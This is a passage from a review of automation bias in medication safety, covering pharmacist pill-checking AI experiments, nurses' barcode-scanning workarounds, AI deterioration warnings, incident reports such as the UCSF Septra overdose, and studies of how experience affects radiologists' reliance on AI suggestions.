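Experiments at the University of Michigan do include a comparison without software, but for a different task. Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle of pills, a pharmacist checks that the pills are the drug on the label. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists did this on a computer by comparing a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference picture. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an AI system. In each set, 24 bottles held the wrong pills.

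The AI marked whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched the prescribed drug. Half of the pharmacists saw only these marks. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence, based on 50 separate predictions for each photograph. The AI gave wrong advice on 18 of the 100 bottles. It recommended rejecting 16 that were correctly filled and accepting two that were not.

| Bottle and advice | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Correct with AI and confidence chart |
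|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row is the most relevant here because it shows what pharmacists did when the AI missed a mistake. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions. Pharmacists correctly rejected 25 bottles (83%) with the confidence chart and 23 (77%) without it. A difference of two decisions is no evidence for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the chart protected pharmacists from this kind of bad advice. Neither figure is clearly different from the 81.2% that pharmacists correctly rejected without the AI.

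Even a real fall would have been hard to interpret. The bottles the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too, because its errors tend to involve pills that look alike. The pharmacists who worked without AI also saw different photographs.

The evidence of commission errors is much stronger. Each group made 240 decisions in which the AI's advice to reject the bottle was wrong. Pharmacists who did not see the chart rejected the bottle in about 45 of these, compared with about 13 expected from their error rate without AI. A wrong rejection would usually lead to an unnecessary second check, which is far less serious than giving a patient the wrong drug.

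The chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious. They rejected more of the bottles with the wrong pills, but also more of the correctly filled ones that the AI had approved. As a result, their overall accuracy (93.1%) was slightly lower than that of pharmacists who saw the advice without the chart (94.2%), though both groups did better than pharmacists working alone (91.3%). The chart may still be worthwhile, because a missed mistake can do much more harm than an unnecessary check. But with only 15 pharmacists in each group, a few unusually careful ones could have produced the difference.

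As in the experiments with doctors, errors were far more common than they would be at work. Nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong, compared with the 1.5% error rate that Lester and colleagues cite for dispensed prescriptions. The researchers also chose photographs that lowered the AI's accuracy in identifying pills from 98.5% to 79%.

The AI in this experiment also approved each bottle explicitly, with green ticks, which differs from showing no alert. In a later experiment that came closer to a missing alert, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists checked 100 bottles with advice visible from the start and another 100 with an AI that appeared only when it disagreed with their decision. In the second setup, if the pharmacist accepted the wrong pills and the AI made the same mistake, no warning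 appeared, just as when a drug checker misses an interaction.

After each bottle, pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Trust fell by about 16 points after the AI made a mistake and rose by only three after it was right. Kim and colleagues also conclude that trust fell most when the AI challenged a correct decision to accept a bottle. That finding is uncertain because the paper's trial counts for each type of error don't match its stated design.

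In a real pharmacy, pharmacists can recognise a false alert as soon as they check it, but nobody tells them straight away when the software misses a danger, and they may never find out. They are therefore least likely to learn about the errors that should make them trust the software less when it shows no alert.

The 50 pharmacists also checked 100 bottles without AI. Comparing their decisions with and without it could show whether pharmacists catch fewer mistakes when they expect an AI to flag them, but the paper reports only how much they trusted the AI.

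## Does barcode scanning make nurses check less?

The nurse is the last person who can stop an error that the doctor and pharmacist missed, but may also make new ones, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient. According to Helmons (2009), staff intercept fewer than 2% of errors made in giving drugs, so these errors usually reach the patient. Barcode scanning adds a check at the bedside, but nurses may become less careful if they take an accepted scan as proof that the drug is safe.

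### What a scan can and cannot detect

A scan can catch the wrong patient, the wrong drug, the wrong tablet strength or a dose that is not due, but it can't catch a mistaken order like the one for gemfibrozil in the first section.

A scan also can't detect the wrong drug under the right label. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns that a pharmacy can stick a correct label on the wrong medicine, sometimes covering the part of the manufacturer's label that would have exposed the mistake. Mislabelling was the most frequent cause of barcode-related errors in reports sent to MEDMARX, a US database of medication errors, between June and August 2006.

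Finally, scanning a package doesn't check what the nurse does with its contents. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, give the example of a 10 mg syringe of morphine for a patient who should get 4 mg. The scan identifies the syringe, but the nurse has to stop injecting at the right point and correct the record. A scan also cannot stop a nurse from injecting a liquid meant to be swallowed, and it won't normally show that a patient's blood pressure has dropped since the doctor ordered a drug to lower it.

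### How much scanning reduces errors

The best-known evaluation is *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, which Eric Poon and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2010. Observers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston watched nurses give 14,041 doses before and after their wards received scanners and an electronic drug chart.

| | Before | After |
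|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with such an error that could have caused harm | 3.1% | 1.6% |

That is about one fewer error for every 21 doses, and one fewer potentially harmful error for every 67. The reduction can't all be attributed to the scanner, because the electronic chart was introduced at the same time and ended the copying of orders by hand.

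The 6.8% includes any mistakes that nurses made because they bypassed the scanner or trusted it too much, so scanning clearly prevented more of the errors that Poon counted than it caused. But the observers judged each dose against the doctor's order, so a dangerous drug given exactly as ordered counted as correct. The study therefore could not show whether nurses had become less likely to question a bad order, which is where too much trust in the scanner would do most harm.

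Other evaluations report varying effects on error rates. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (2023) cites reductions of up to 54%. A systematic review summarised in PSNet's *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (2010) found that scanning did not unequivocally reduce errors, but it helped identify errors that standard methods miss. A hospital that counts only the errors it knows about can therefore appear to make more errors after it introduces scanners.

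*An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a UK hospital, one with scanners and one without. Nurses with scanners identified more of their patients before giving them drugs than nurses without, who identified only 74%. Scanning a wristband presumably counted as identification, so the difference does not show whether nurses also read the name or asked the patient. Only one of the scanners' 14 warnings concerned a real error. Fourteen warnings are too few to give a reliable rate, but if most are false, scanners could cause alert fatigue too.

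### Fifteen ways around the scanner

After studying the errors caused by ordering software, Koppel worked with colleagues who were already observing barcode scanning at five US hospitals. One was a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest, and the other four belonged to one East Coast system. Between 2003 and 2006 the team made 62 structured observations of nurses giving drugs, shadowed 31 nurses, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers. They also attended staff meetings, helped one hospital map how the process could fail, and analysed a month of computer logs from the four East Coast hospitals.

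They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skip a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient. In one, they do steps out of order, recording a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven change a step or add one. Some nurses scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet, so the system could not detect a different strength in one of the others. Others muted the alarm to avoid waking patients, or left the computer cart in the corridor, so they could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient.

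Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes, most of which have little to do with careless nurses. Batteries died, the wireless connection dropped and carts did not fit through doors. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by stickers reminding staff to scan them. Pharmacies sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet.

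Koppel and colleagues use "override" to mean recording a dose without a confirming scan. The logs show that nurses overrode the drug scan for 10.3% of doses and the patient scan 4.2% of the times they gave a patient drugs. The table gives the main reasons nurses entered, and some overrides appear under more than one reason.

| Reason | Drug scan (31,772 overrides) | Patient scan (6,035 overrides) |
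|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, cause not specified | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode or wristband missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Equipment failure, such as a flat battery | 575 | 1,334 |
| Patient in isolation, off the ward or given the drug elsewhere | 259 | 703 |

If these reasons are accurate, most overrides came from faulty barcodes and equipment, and few from nurses who thought scanning unnecessary. But a nurse who didn't try very hard to scan could also give "would not scan" as the reason.

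The scanners also prevented mistakes. Over a year at the four East Coast hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch warnings, or about 65 a day. Koppel and colleagues did not count medication errors or injuries, so their study cannot show how many patients the workarounds harmed. The nurses also knew someone was watching them, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual.

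The hospitals' equipment is now about 20 years old, but similar problems persist. On the children's wards studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), wristband printers broke down, staff borrowed the scanning laptops for other jobs, and spilled liquid medicines made barcodes illegible. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of interview and observation studies, found that interruptions and a poor fit with the ward's routine can easily undo the benefits of scanning.

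### A spare wristband at the desk

One of the 15 workarounds is to print an extra copy of a patient's wristband and scan that instead. Koppel and colleagues found copies on doorjambs, supply cupboards and clipboards, and some nurses wore several patients' barcodes around their sleeves. Nurses who scan a copy don't have to take the scanner to the bedside or wake the patient.

Suppose Mrs Adams takes warfarin, Mrs Brown does not, and the two swapped beds during the afternoon. A nurse at the desk scans a copy of Mrs Adams's wristband and then a warfarin tablet. The drug, dose and time match her order, so the software accepts the scan and the nurse records the dose as given. The nurse then takes the tablet to Mrs Adams's old bed and gives it to Mrs Brown.

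The software still checked the tablet against the order, but not who would take it. Scanning the wristband on Mrs Brown's arm would have triggered a warning. Instead, she got a drug that could make her bleed, and Mrs Adams missed a dose that her chart shows she received. The nurse could still have prevented the mistake by asking the patient's name.

The log will show two successful scans and no override, so the rates of 10.3% and 4.2% leave out this workaround and any other that produces a normal-looking scan.

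### Trusting the scan too much

A nurse shows automation bias by giving a drug because the scanner accepted it, without reading the label or considering whether the patient should have it. This usually leads to an omission error. A nurse who scans a spare wristband has the opposite problem and relies on the scanner too little, because the scan has become a formality.

The first workaround on Koppel and colleagues' list is scanning a drug without looking at the label, the dose or the patient's medication list. One of the 31 causes they identified for workarounds is a "false sense of security". They found this cause through observation, interviews and meetings, but don't report how many nurses it affected. Trusting the scanner is especially risky if nurses listen for a beep and don't look at the screen, because they could confuse the beep for an accepted scan with the one for a mismatch.

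Interviews show that staff value scanning partly because it replaces other checks. Hospital pharmacists in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026) said that it saved time by replacing a colleague's manual double-check. A scanner is probably better than a tired colleague at matching a label to an order, but the colleague might notice an absurd dose. Nurses in Saudi Arabia expressed strong confidence in scanning in *It’s Not Just a System Error* (2026). One said of a system that requires a scan before it releases a drug, "It really protects against accidental dosing". The nurses also insisted that technology should not replace their own vigilance. Interviews are weak evidence of whether staff check less on a busy shift.

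A nurse's trust in a scan contributed to the 39-fold antibiotic overdose. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes another incident, in which a patient should have received the seizure drug Dilantin, but someone in the pharmacy had entered diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the drug cabinet's screen didn't match the handwritten entry on the medication record, but believed the screen. The patient received 300 mg of diltiazem, and staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate were dangerously low.

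This evidence is unusually clear because the nurse saw the right answer and rejected it. Even so, the nurse may have trusted the pharmacist more than the machine, assuming that the pharmacy had changed the order. PSQH also attributes the pharmacy's mistake to automation bias, but it could equally have been a slip, since both drug names begin with the same sound and may appear close together in a pick list. The case also involved a cabinet's display, which shows a drug name that the nurse can read and compare, whereas a scanner may only signal a match.

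There is also some evidence that scanning makes nurses check more. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites an observational study that suggested drug rounds could take longer with scanning because nurses did more checking.

The evidence that nurses bypass scanners is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they trust them too much. The evidence of bypassing comes from direct observation and more than 300,000 logged doses, while the evidence of excessive trust consists of uncounted observations, opinions and a few incidents. Excessive trust may still be common without appearing in the logs, which record overrides but not whether a nurse who scans also reads the label.

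An experiment like Lyell's with drug alerts could measure how scanning affects checking. Nurses would give drugs to simulated patients. Some nurses would use a scanner and others would not, and a few packets would contain the wrong drug under the right label. If the nurses with scanners missed more of these packets, scanning would have made them check less.

### Infusion pumps with dose limits

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. "Smart" pumps also store a list of drugs with dose limits, and warn the nurse if the rate is outside those limits. A nurse can rely on the limits too little, by running the pump without selecting the drug, or too much, by assuming that a rate is right because the pump accepted it. Limits wide enough for most patients will allow some doses that are too high for a frail patient.

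*Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013), a review of how nurses work around hospital systems, includes two studies of smart pumps. Such studies can show that nurses avoid the pump's safeguards, but they don't show whether nurses who use the safeguards check the infusion rate less carefully.

### Nurses and wrong AI warnings

Nurses also use software that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate, and researchers have tested what happens when it is wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past intensive care cases each by rating their concern about the patient. A good assessor would give high ratings to emergencies and low ratings to the others.

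According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, participants also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The fall can exceed 100% because the percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. If they normally rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, a fall of 100% would remove that gap, and a fall of 120% would mean they worried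 slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

These results are for the AI's worst predictions, so they don't show how much harm it would do on average. But participants working without the AI easily handled some of the cases it got badly wrong. The AI's notes helped little, even when the highlighted data contradicted its prediction, much as heatmaps did little to help Jabbour's clinicians.

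Morey's participants followed the prediction even though they had the patient's data in front of them, whereas Lyell's students had to open a handbook to discover that the software was wrong. AI Frontiers reports that Morey's participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and that the researchers do not blame a lack of effort or a conscious decision to defer to it. If that is right, telling nurses to look at the patient's data may not be enough. However, nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses may be more confident in their own assessment.

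Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, describes a study by Kücking and colleagues that included practising staff. In it, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around wounds was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a right answer about tenfold, and wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy. These results are for nurses and physicians combined.

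Tajima also used a simulation to estimate that AI would have to be about 89% accurate for inexperienced nurses to make errors in fewer than 10% of complex decisions. The estimate is weak evidence about nurses because the data on how far people rely on AI came from internet users predicting whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima calls for tests of how nurses actually behave.

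Some nurses may dismiss AI warnings before the warnings can mislead them. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 27% as tending to trust AI too much, 32% as resisting it and 41% as balanced. The nurses reported only what they intended to do, so the survey cannot show whether those in the balanced group would recognise a wrong alert.

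## What do patient safety reports show?

Hospitals ask staff to report medication errors and near misses, and they investigate some of the worst in detail. These reports describe real patients and shifts, but the people who write them usually know the outcome. The best-known investigation involving automation bias examined the 39-fold antibiotic overdose mentioned in earlier sections.

### From one tablet to 39

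In 2013 a 16-year-old boy came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and he took the antibiotic Septra. He should have received one tablet but swallowed 38½. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the case. In the UCSF interview *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he argued that the error could happen anywhere if it could happen with one of the best computer systems on the market.

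According to Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist told a resident to change her drug order for a boy so that the dose came to 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the software took it as milligrams per kilogram and multiplied it by the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ tablets, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg.

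Accounts differ on why the field was set to that unit. Salber writes that the system kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. EyeWorld reports that it defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg, and the boy weighed less than that. *Clinical Informatics Team Members’ Perspectives on Health Information Technology Safety* describes a confusing screen that forced weight-based dosing for children. Whichever account is right, the design was at fault. The resident also failed to notice the unit, but she thought she had ordered one tablet, and nothing suggests that she trusted the computer's figure over her own.

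An alert then warned her about the dose, and she dismissed it. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports that the system produced a great many alerts, often for trivial reasons, and could not distinguish serious errors from minor ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* adds that colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts. Most accounts call this alert fatigue, though her attention may never have declined if she followed that advice from the start. Poor design also contributed, since a warning about a 39-fold overdose should not look like a routine one.

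The order went to the pharmacist next. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that the hospital allowed no children's order to go straight from doctor to nurse. The pharmacist also received alerts, and he approved the order. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Wachter thinks the staff saw what they expected to see. The pharmacist had just asked for 160 mg, and the new order contained the number 160, so his expectation would have come from his own request rather than from trust in the software. He may also have been used to dismissing alerts, or have assumed that the doctor had checked the dose. The published accounts don't establish which of these factors led him to approve the order.

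A robot in the pharmacy then packed the tablets. *Clinical Informatics Team Members' Perspectives* describes it as a "double check" that replaced a person. A robot can check that what it packed matches the order but not whether the order is strange, and a technician counting out 39 antibiotic tablets might have noticed that it was. This was a design failure, and if anyone trusted the machine too much, it was whoever decided that it could replace a human check.

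The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the first tablet instead. The scanner confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study, then gave him the tablets.

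The accounts record a doubt that the computer settled only at the nurse's step, which is the best evidence of automation bias in the case. The scan could not show whether the order was correct, because the software compared the tablets with that same order. *The Nurse*, Wachter's chapter about her, opens with a definition of automation bias. But she had other reasons to give the tablets. A doctor and a pharmacist had both approved the order, and she may have trusted them as much as the scanner. Salber adds that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. A nurse with a paper chart might have given the tablets too, although without a scanner she would have had one less reason not to interrupt the head nurse.

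### How investigators infer automation bias

Wachter could ask the nurse what she had been thinking, but most investigators have to infer this from a written report alone. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, makes such an inference in its PSQH article about the incident described in the last section, in which a patient received diltiazem instead of Dilantin.

ISMP attributes two errors to automation bias. This inference is sound in the nurse's case because, according to the report, the nurse noticed the correct handwritten entry but followed the drug cabinet's screen instead.

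The inference about the pharmacy is weaker. PSQH reports that the staff member typed "dil" to bring up a list of drugs, was interrupted and then picked the wrong line. The computer had not recommended diltiazem, and the interruption makes a slip a more likely explanation.

The article supports its interpretation of the incident with research in which clinicians abandoned correct decisions for a computer's wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. Because these figures make automation bias a reasonable suspicion in any incident involving a computer, they can't show that it occurred in this one.

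In AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a 17-month-old child's record gave a weight of 25 kg, about twice the correct figure, and the mother caught the mistake. The commentary attributes the error to automation complacency, a closely related idea in which people monitor a system less because they trust it. It suggests that the clinician might have noticed the absurd weight if she had needed to write it by hand. That is a fair hypothesis, but the inference is still looser than the previous one, because clinicians also wrote down wrong weights on paper.

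Some nurses have chosen a drug on a cabinet's screen and taken whatever was in the drawer that opened, without reading the label. Human factors experts have called this confirmation bias, or seeing what one expects to see. An investigator could also call it automation bias, so the classification depends partly on which idea the investigator had in mind.

### Thousands of reports, few about trust

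Larger collections of incident reports don't depend on one dramatic case, but they rarely record what clinicians believed. Farah Magrabi and colleagues in Australia developed the most widely used scheme for sorting reports about health information technology. They derived its categories from the problems that staff described in incident reports from several countries (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2020). The scheme first separates technical problems from human ones, such as entering the wrong data.

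The apparent frequency of these incidents depends on how the reports were collected. *Electronic Health Record System-Related Patient Safety Incidents* (Palojoki et al.) summarises Magrabi's first study, in which only 0.2% of the reports in a national database concerned computers, and machine faults outnumbered problems in how people used the computers. Wachter, interviewed by AHRQ PSNet, cites a study in which Gordon Schiff's group attributed 6% of about 100,000 medication errors to technology. The two figures have different denominators, since Magrabi's database covered incidents of every kind, not just medication errors. Wachter thinks 6% is too low because if a doctor misses an important alert after 57 others appeared that day, whoever fills in the form may blame the doctor and not mention the software.

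In 2015, Pennsylvania added a question to its reporting form asking whether health information technology caused or contributed to the event. In *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, Lawes and Grissinger (2017) analysed the 889 medication error reports from the first half of 2016 that listed technology as a cause or contributing factor. The error reached the patient in 615 of them (69%) and caused harm in eight (0.9%). Half of the reports listed the ordering system as a contributor.

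Twenty-one reports mentioned a total of 26 alerts that had appeared, and only three of those alerts changed what the clinician did. When an alert makes a doctor correct an order, there is usually no incident to report, so the collection contains mostly alerts that failed and can't be used to estimate an acceptance rate.

One of those reports describes a doctor's error similar to the one in the UCSF case. A patient's list of home medicines wrongly showed 810 aspirin tablets a day, and a doctor reordered it without noticing, which produced an order for 65,610 mg. She overrode the maximum-dose warnings. Unlike in the UCSF case, the doctor corrected the order, changing it to 81 mg after the pharmacist read it and called her.

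In another 26 reports, the reporter noted that no alert had appeared. In one, a patient received acetaminophen tablets about an hour after an intravenous dose of the same drug. Lawes and Grissinger take these reports as a sign that clinicians depend on alerts. The reports do show that the people who wrote them expected an alert. But they may have thought of the missing alert only after the mistake, when looking for its cause, and the clinician who made the mistake may not have been relying on one.

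Lawes and Grissinger offer better evidence of omission errors in a remark about the electronic drug chart, which reminds nurses when a dose is due. They note that some staff did not give a drug because the chart had not prompted them, but don't say how many. The reports also include doses calculated from a wrong weight. One patient who weighed 46 kg was recorded as 148 kg and received a dose of the anticoagulant enoxaparin calculated for the higher weight. Someone may have trusted the calculated dose or not looked at the weight.

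Serious events are also hard to classify as over-reliance. Lawes and Grissinger cite 120 serious events linked to health technology that US hospitals reported to the Joint Commission, an accrediting body, between 2010 and mid-2013. The leading causes were the human-computer interface (33%), workflow and communication (24%) and clinical content (23%). A case in which a clinician accepted a wrong suggestion could be counted under either the interface or clinical content.

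### Reports about machine-learning devices

The FDA requires manufacturers, importers and health facilities to report when a medical device may have contributed to a death or injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Researchers searched its database and found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 involving 25 devices that use machine learning, in which software learns its rules from examples.

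| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13% of these) |
| How someone used it | 18 (7%) | 10 (56% of these) |

The 93% figure provides little information about artificial intelligence. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 25 reports involved a wrong result attributed to an algorithm. If the reports about the mammography machine were excluded, problems with how devices were used would make up about a fifth of the remaining reports.

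In the American data, problems of use were four times as likely to involve harm as technical problems. Reporting rules may explain part of this gap. A company must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it need not report harmless misuse of a working device, so such misuse is likely to be missing from the data. Magrabi and colleagues analysed every safety event reported from England's national programme for health service computers between 2005 and 2011 (listed in Macquarie University's *Classifying patient safety incidents involving digital health*). They also found that human problems were over-represented among harmful events.

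The 18 reports contain hardly any clear cases of a clinician accepting a machine's wrong answer. Eleven described mistakes in operating a device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. Six of the other seven concerned a home electrocardiogram. Five of those involved people who were having heart attacks while the device displayed "normal sinus rhythm", and one of these people said this delayed the decision to seek emergency care. That resembles an omission error, except that the user was a patient and the device may have been correct, because it detects abnormal rhythms, not heart attacks, and the rhythm can be normal during a heart attack. In the last case, a patient's blood sugar fell too low because the user followed the software's recommendation to give insulin but not its recommendation to give carbohydrate.

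This is weak evidence that automation bias is rare. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and they seldom know what a doctor thought when reading the screen. The researchers also categorized each event by its main cause alone, but automation bias requires both a software error and a person who accepts it. If an algorithm misreads a scan and a radiologist agrees, the event may be counted only as an algorithm error, which leaves out the radiologist's part.

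Jabin's *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* describes these systems as fundamental to research and governance because they allow incidents to be compared. A new category for automation bias could help, but only if the report form also had fields for what the software showed, what the clinician thought before seeing it and what else the clinician checked.

A later count from the FDA's database found 489 adverse events among about 690 devices that use artificial intelligence, all involving 36 of the devices. The other 95% may have been safe or little used, or their problems may have gone unreported. Cohen (2025) examined reports on about 950 devices approved from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the FDA's reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

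### What never reaches a report

Patient safety reports can't be used to estimate the rate of automation bias. They capture only some of the cases in which a clinician followed a wrong suggestion from the software, and they don't record how many wrong suggestions clinicians saw. Twenty such reports could come from 25 wrong suggestions or from 25,000. Trends are also hard to interpret. Pennsylvania received 274 reports of events blamed on technology in the second quarter of 2015 and 397 in the fourth, a rise of 45%. Hospitals had only just started answering the new question, so the rise probably reflects a change in reporting more than a change in errors.

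Reporting systems are also more likely to miss automation bias than errors that staff notice immediately, such as a dropped tablet. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion believes it is right and has no reason to report it unless something later exposes the mistake. In the UCSF case, a seizure exposed it, and in the diltiazem case, dangerously low blood pressure did. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation may lead to years of unnecessary treatment without any such event. The 36 accepted errors in the Swedish study were found only because experts re-read the tracings. Software that silently stops raising alerts can also go unreported for years.

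Hospitals can find some hidden errors by searching their own data. Kirkendall, Kouril and Dexheimer (2016), in *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events*, looked for overdoses by comparing prescribing alerts with records of the drugs that patients received. The method does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Because it starts from an alert, it is suited to finding overrides that let a dangerous dose through, but it would miss omission errors that follow when no alert appears.

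Finally, investigators know the outcome, which makes a clinician's trust in the software look careless. Anyone who knows that the boy took 39 tablets and had a seizure will wonder how the nurse could have believed the scanner. But the scanner was part of a system that Wachter himself considers safer than paper, and he told The World that people defer to technology because they are used to it "being righter than we are". When he asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she recalled admiring the boy for taking so many pills. Apparently the dose no longer alarmed her by the time she gave it to him.

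Researchers could measure how much hindsight affects reviewers' judgments by giving them the same incident with different endings. Half would read that the patient had a seizure and half that he was unharmed, and all would judge whether the nurse had relied too much on the scan. If the first group said yes more often, their judgments would partly reflect the outcome, since the nurse's reasoning was the same in both versions.

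## Who is misled most, and on which tasks?

Incident reports rarely record how experienced a clinician was or how hard the software's answer was to check, so the evidence on both comes from experiments. In most of them, junior clinicians give more wrong answers than senior ones when the software is wrong. Junior clinicians also get more cases wrong without the software, so this difference doesn't prove that they trust it more.

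### Novices and experts reading mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

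Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for five months on average, the moderately experienced for 13 months and the very experienced for nearly 11 years.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
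| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

The inexperienced radiologists seem to have trusted the system much more than themselves. They typically rated its accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, although it was wrong on about 30% of the last 40 mammograms. They were also more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

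### Why a gap in knowledge can look like a gap in trust

The radiologists never graded the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 each group would have got right alone. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have got 76% right and the inexperienced ones 33%. If the wrong suggestions made both groups give up 40% of their right answers, their scores would fall to 46% and 20%, almost exactly what Dratsch and colleagues found. In this example, both groups trust the suggestions equally, and their scores differ only because the very experienced radiologists know more.

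The nearly identical scores with correct suggestions don't rule this out. A novice who cannot grade a mammogram can still get it right by copying a correct suggestion, so a lack of skill may not show until the suggestion is wrong. Trust probably played some part too, given how the inexperienced radiologists rated themselves. But that trust may have been reasonable, because someone who is right a third of the time would do better following a system that is right 70% of the time.

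Counting only changes from right to wrong, as Goddard did with general practitioners, helps to separate doctors' knowledge from their trust in the advice. The less experienced doctors switched answers more often, but they did not make significantly more of these harmful changes. Doctors with more wrong answers to correct would be expected to switch more. However, the 26 doctors made only 27 harmful changes in total, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

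One comparison with unaided reading found the largest losses in cancer detection among the best readers. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes Povyakalo and colleagues' re-analysis of an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the software, the 44 weaker readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the relatively easy cancers, but the six strongest readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 relatively difficult ones.

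Strong readers' detection of difficult cancers can fall further than weak readers', because weak readers would miss many of them anyway. But the loss was only about 13 of 90 readings. If luck in the unaided readings partly explains why some of the six strong readers ranked among the best, their scores would probably have fallen on a second reading even without the software.

### Trainees in breast imaging and autism

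In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), training seemed to protect residents almost completely from being misled. Twenty radiology residents read written reports on 15 invented patients, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were more advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

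| Right decision about what to do next | Suitable estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

This experiment had no cases without AI either, and the early residents clearly knew less. Even when the patient had cancer and the estimate was suitable, they chose the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues accept that this may reflect a gap in skill unrelated to the AI.

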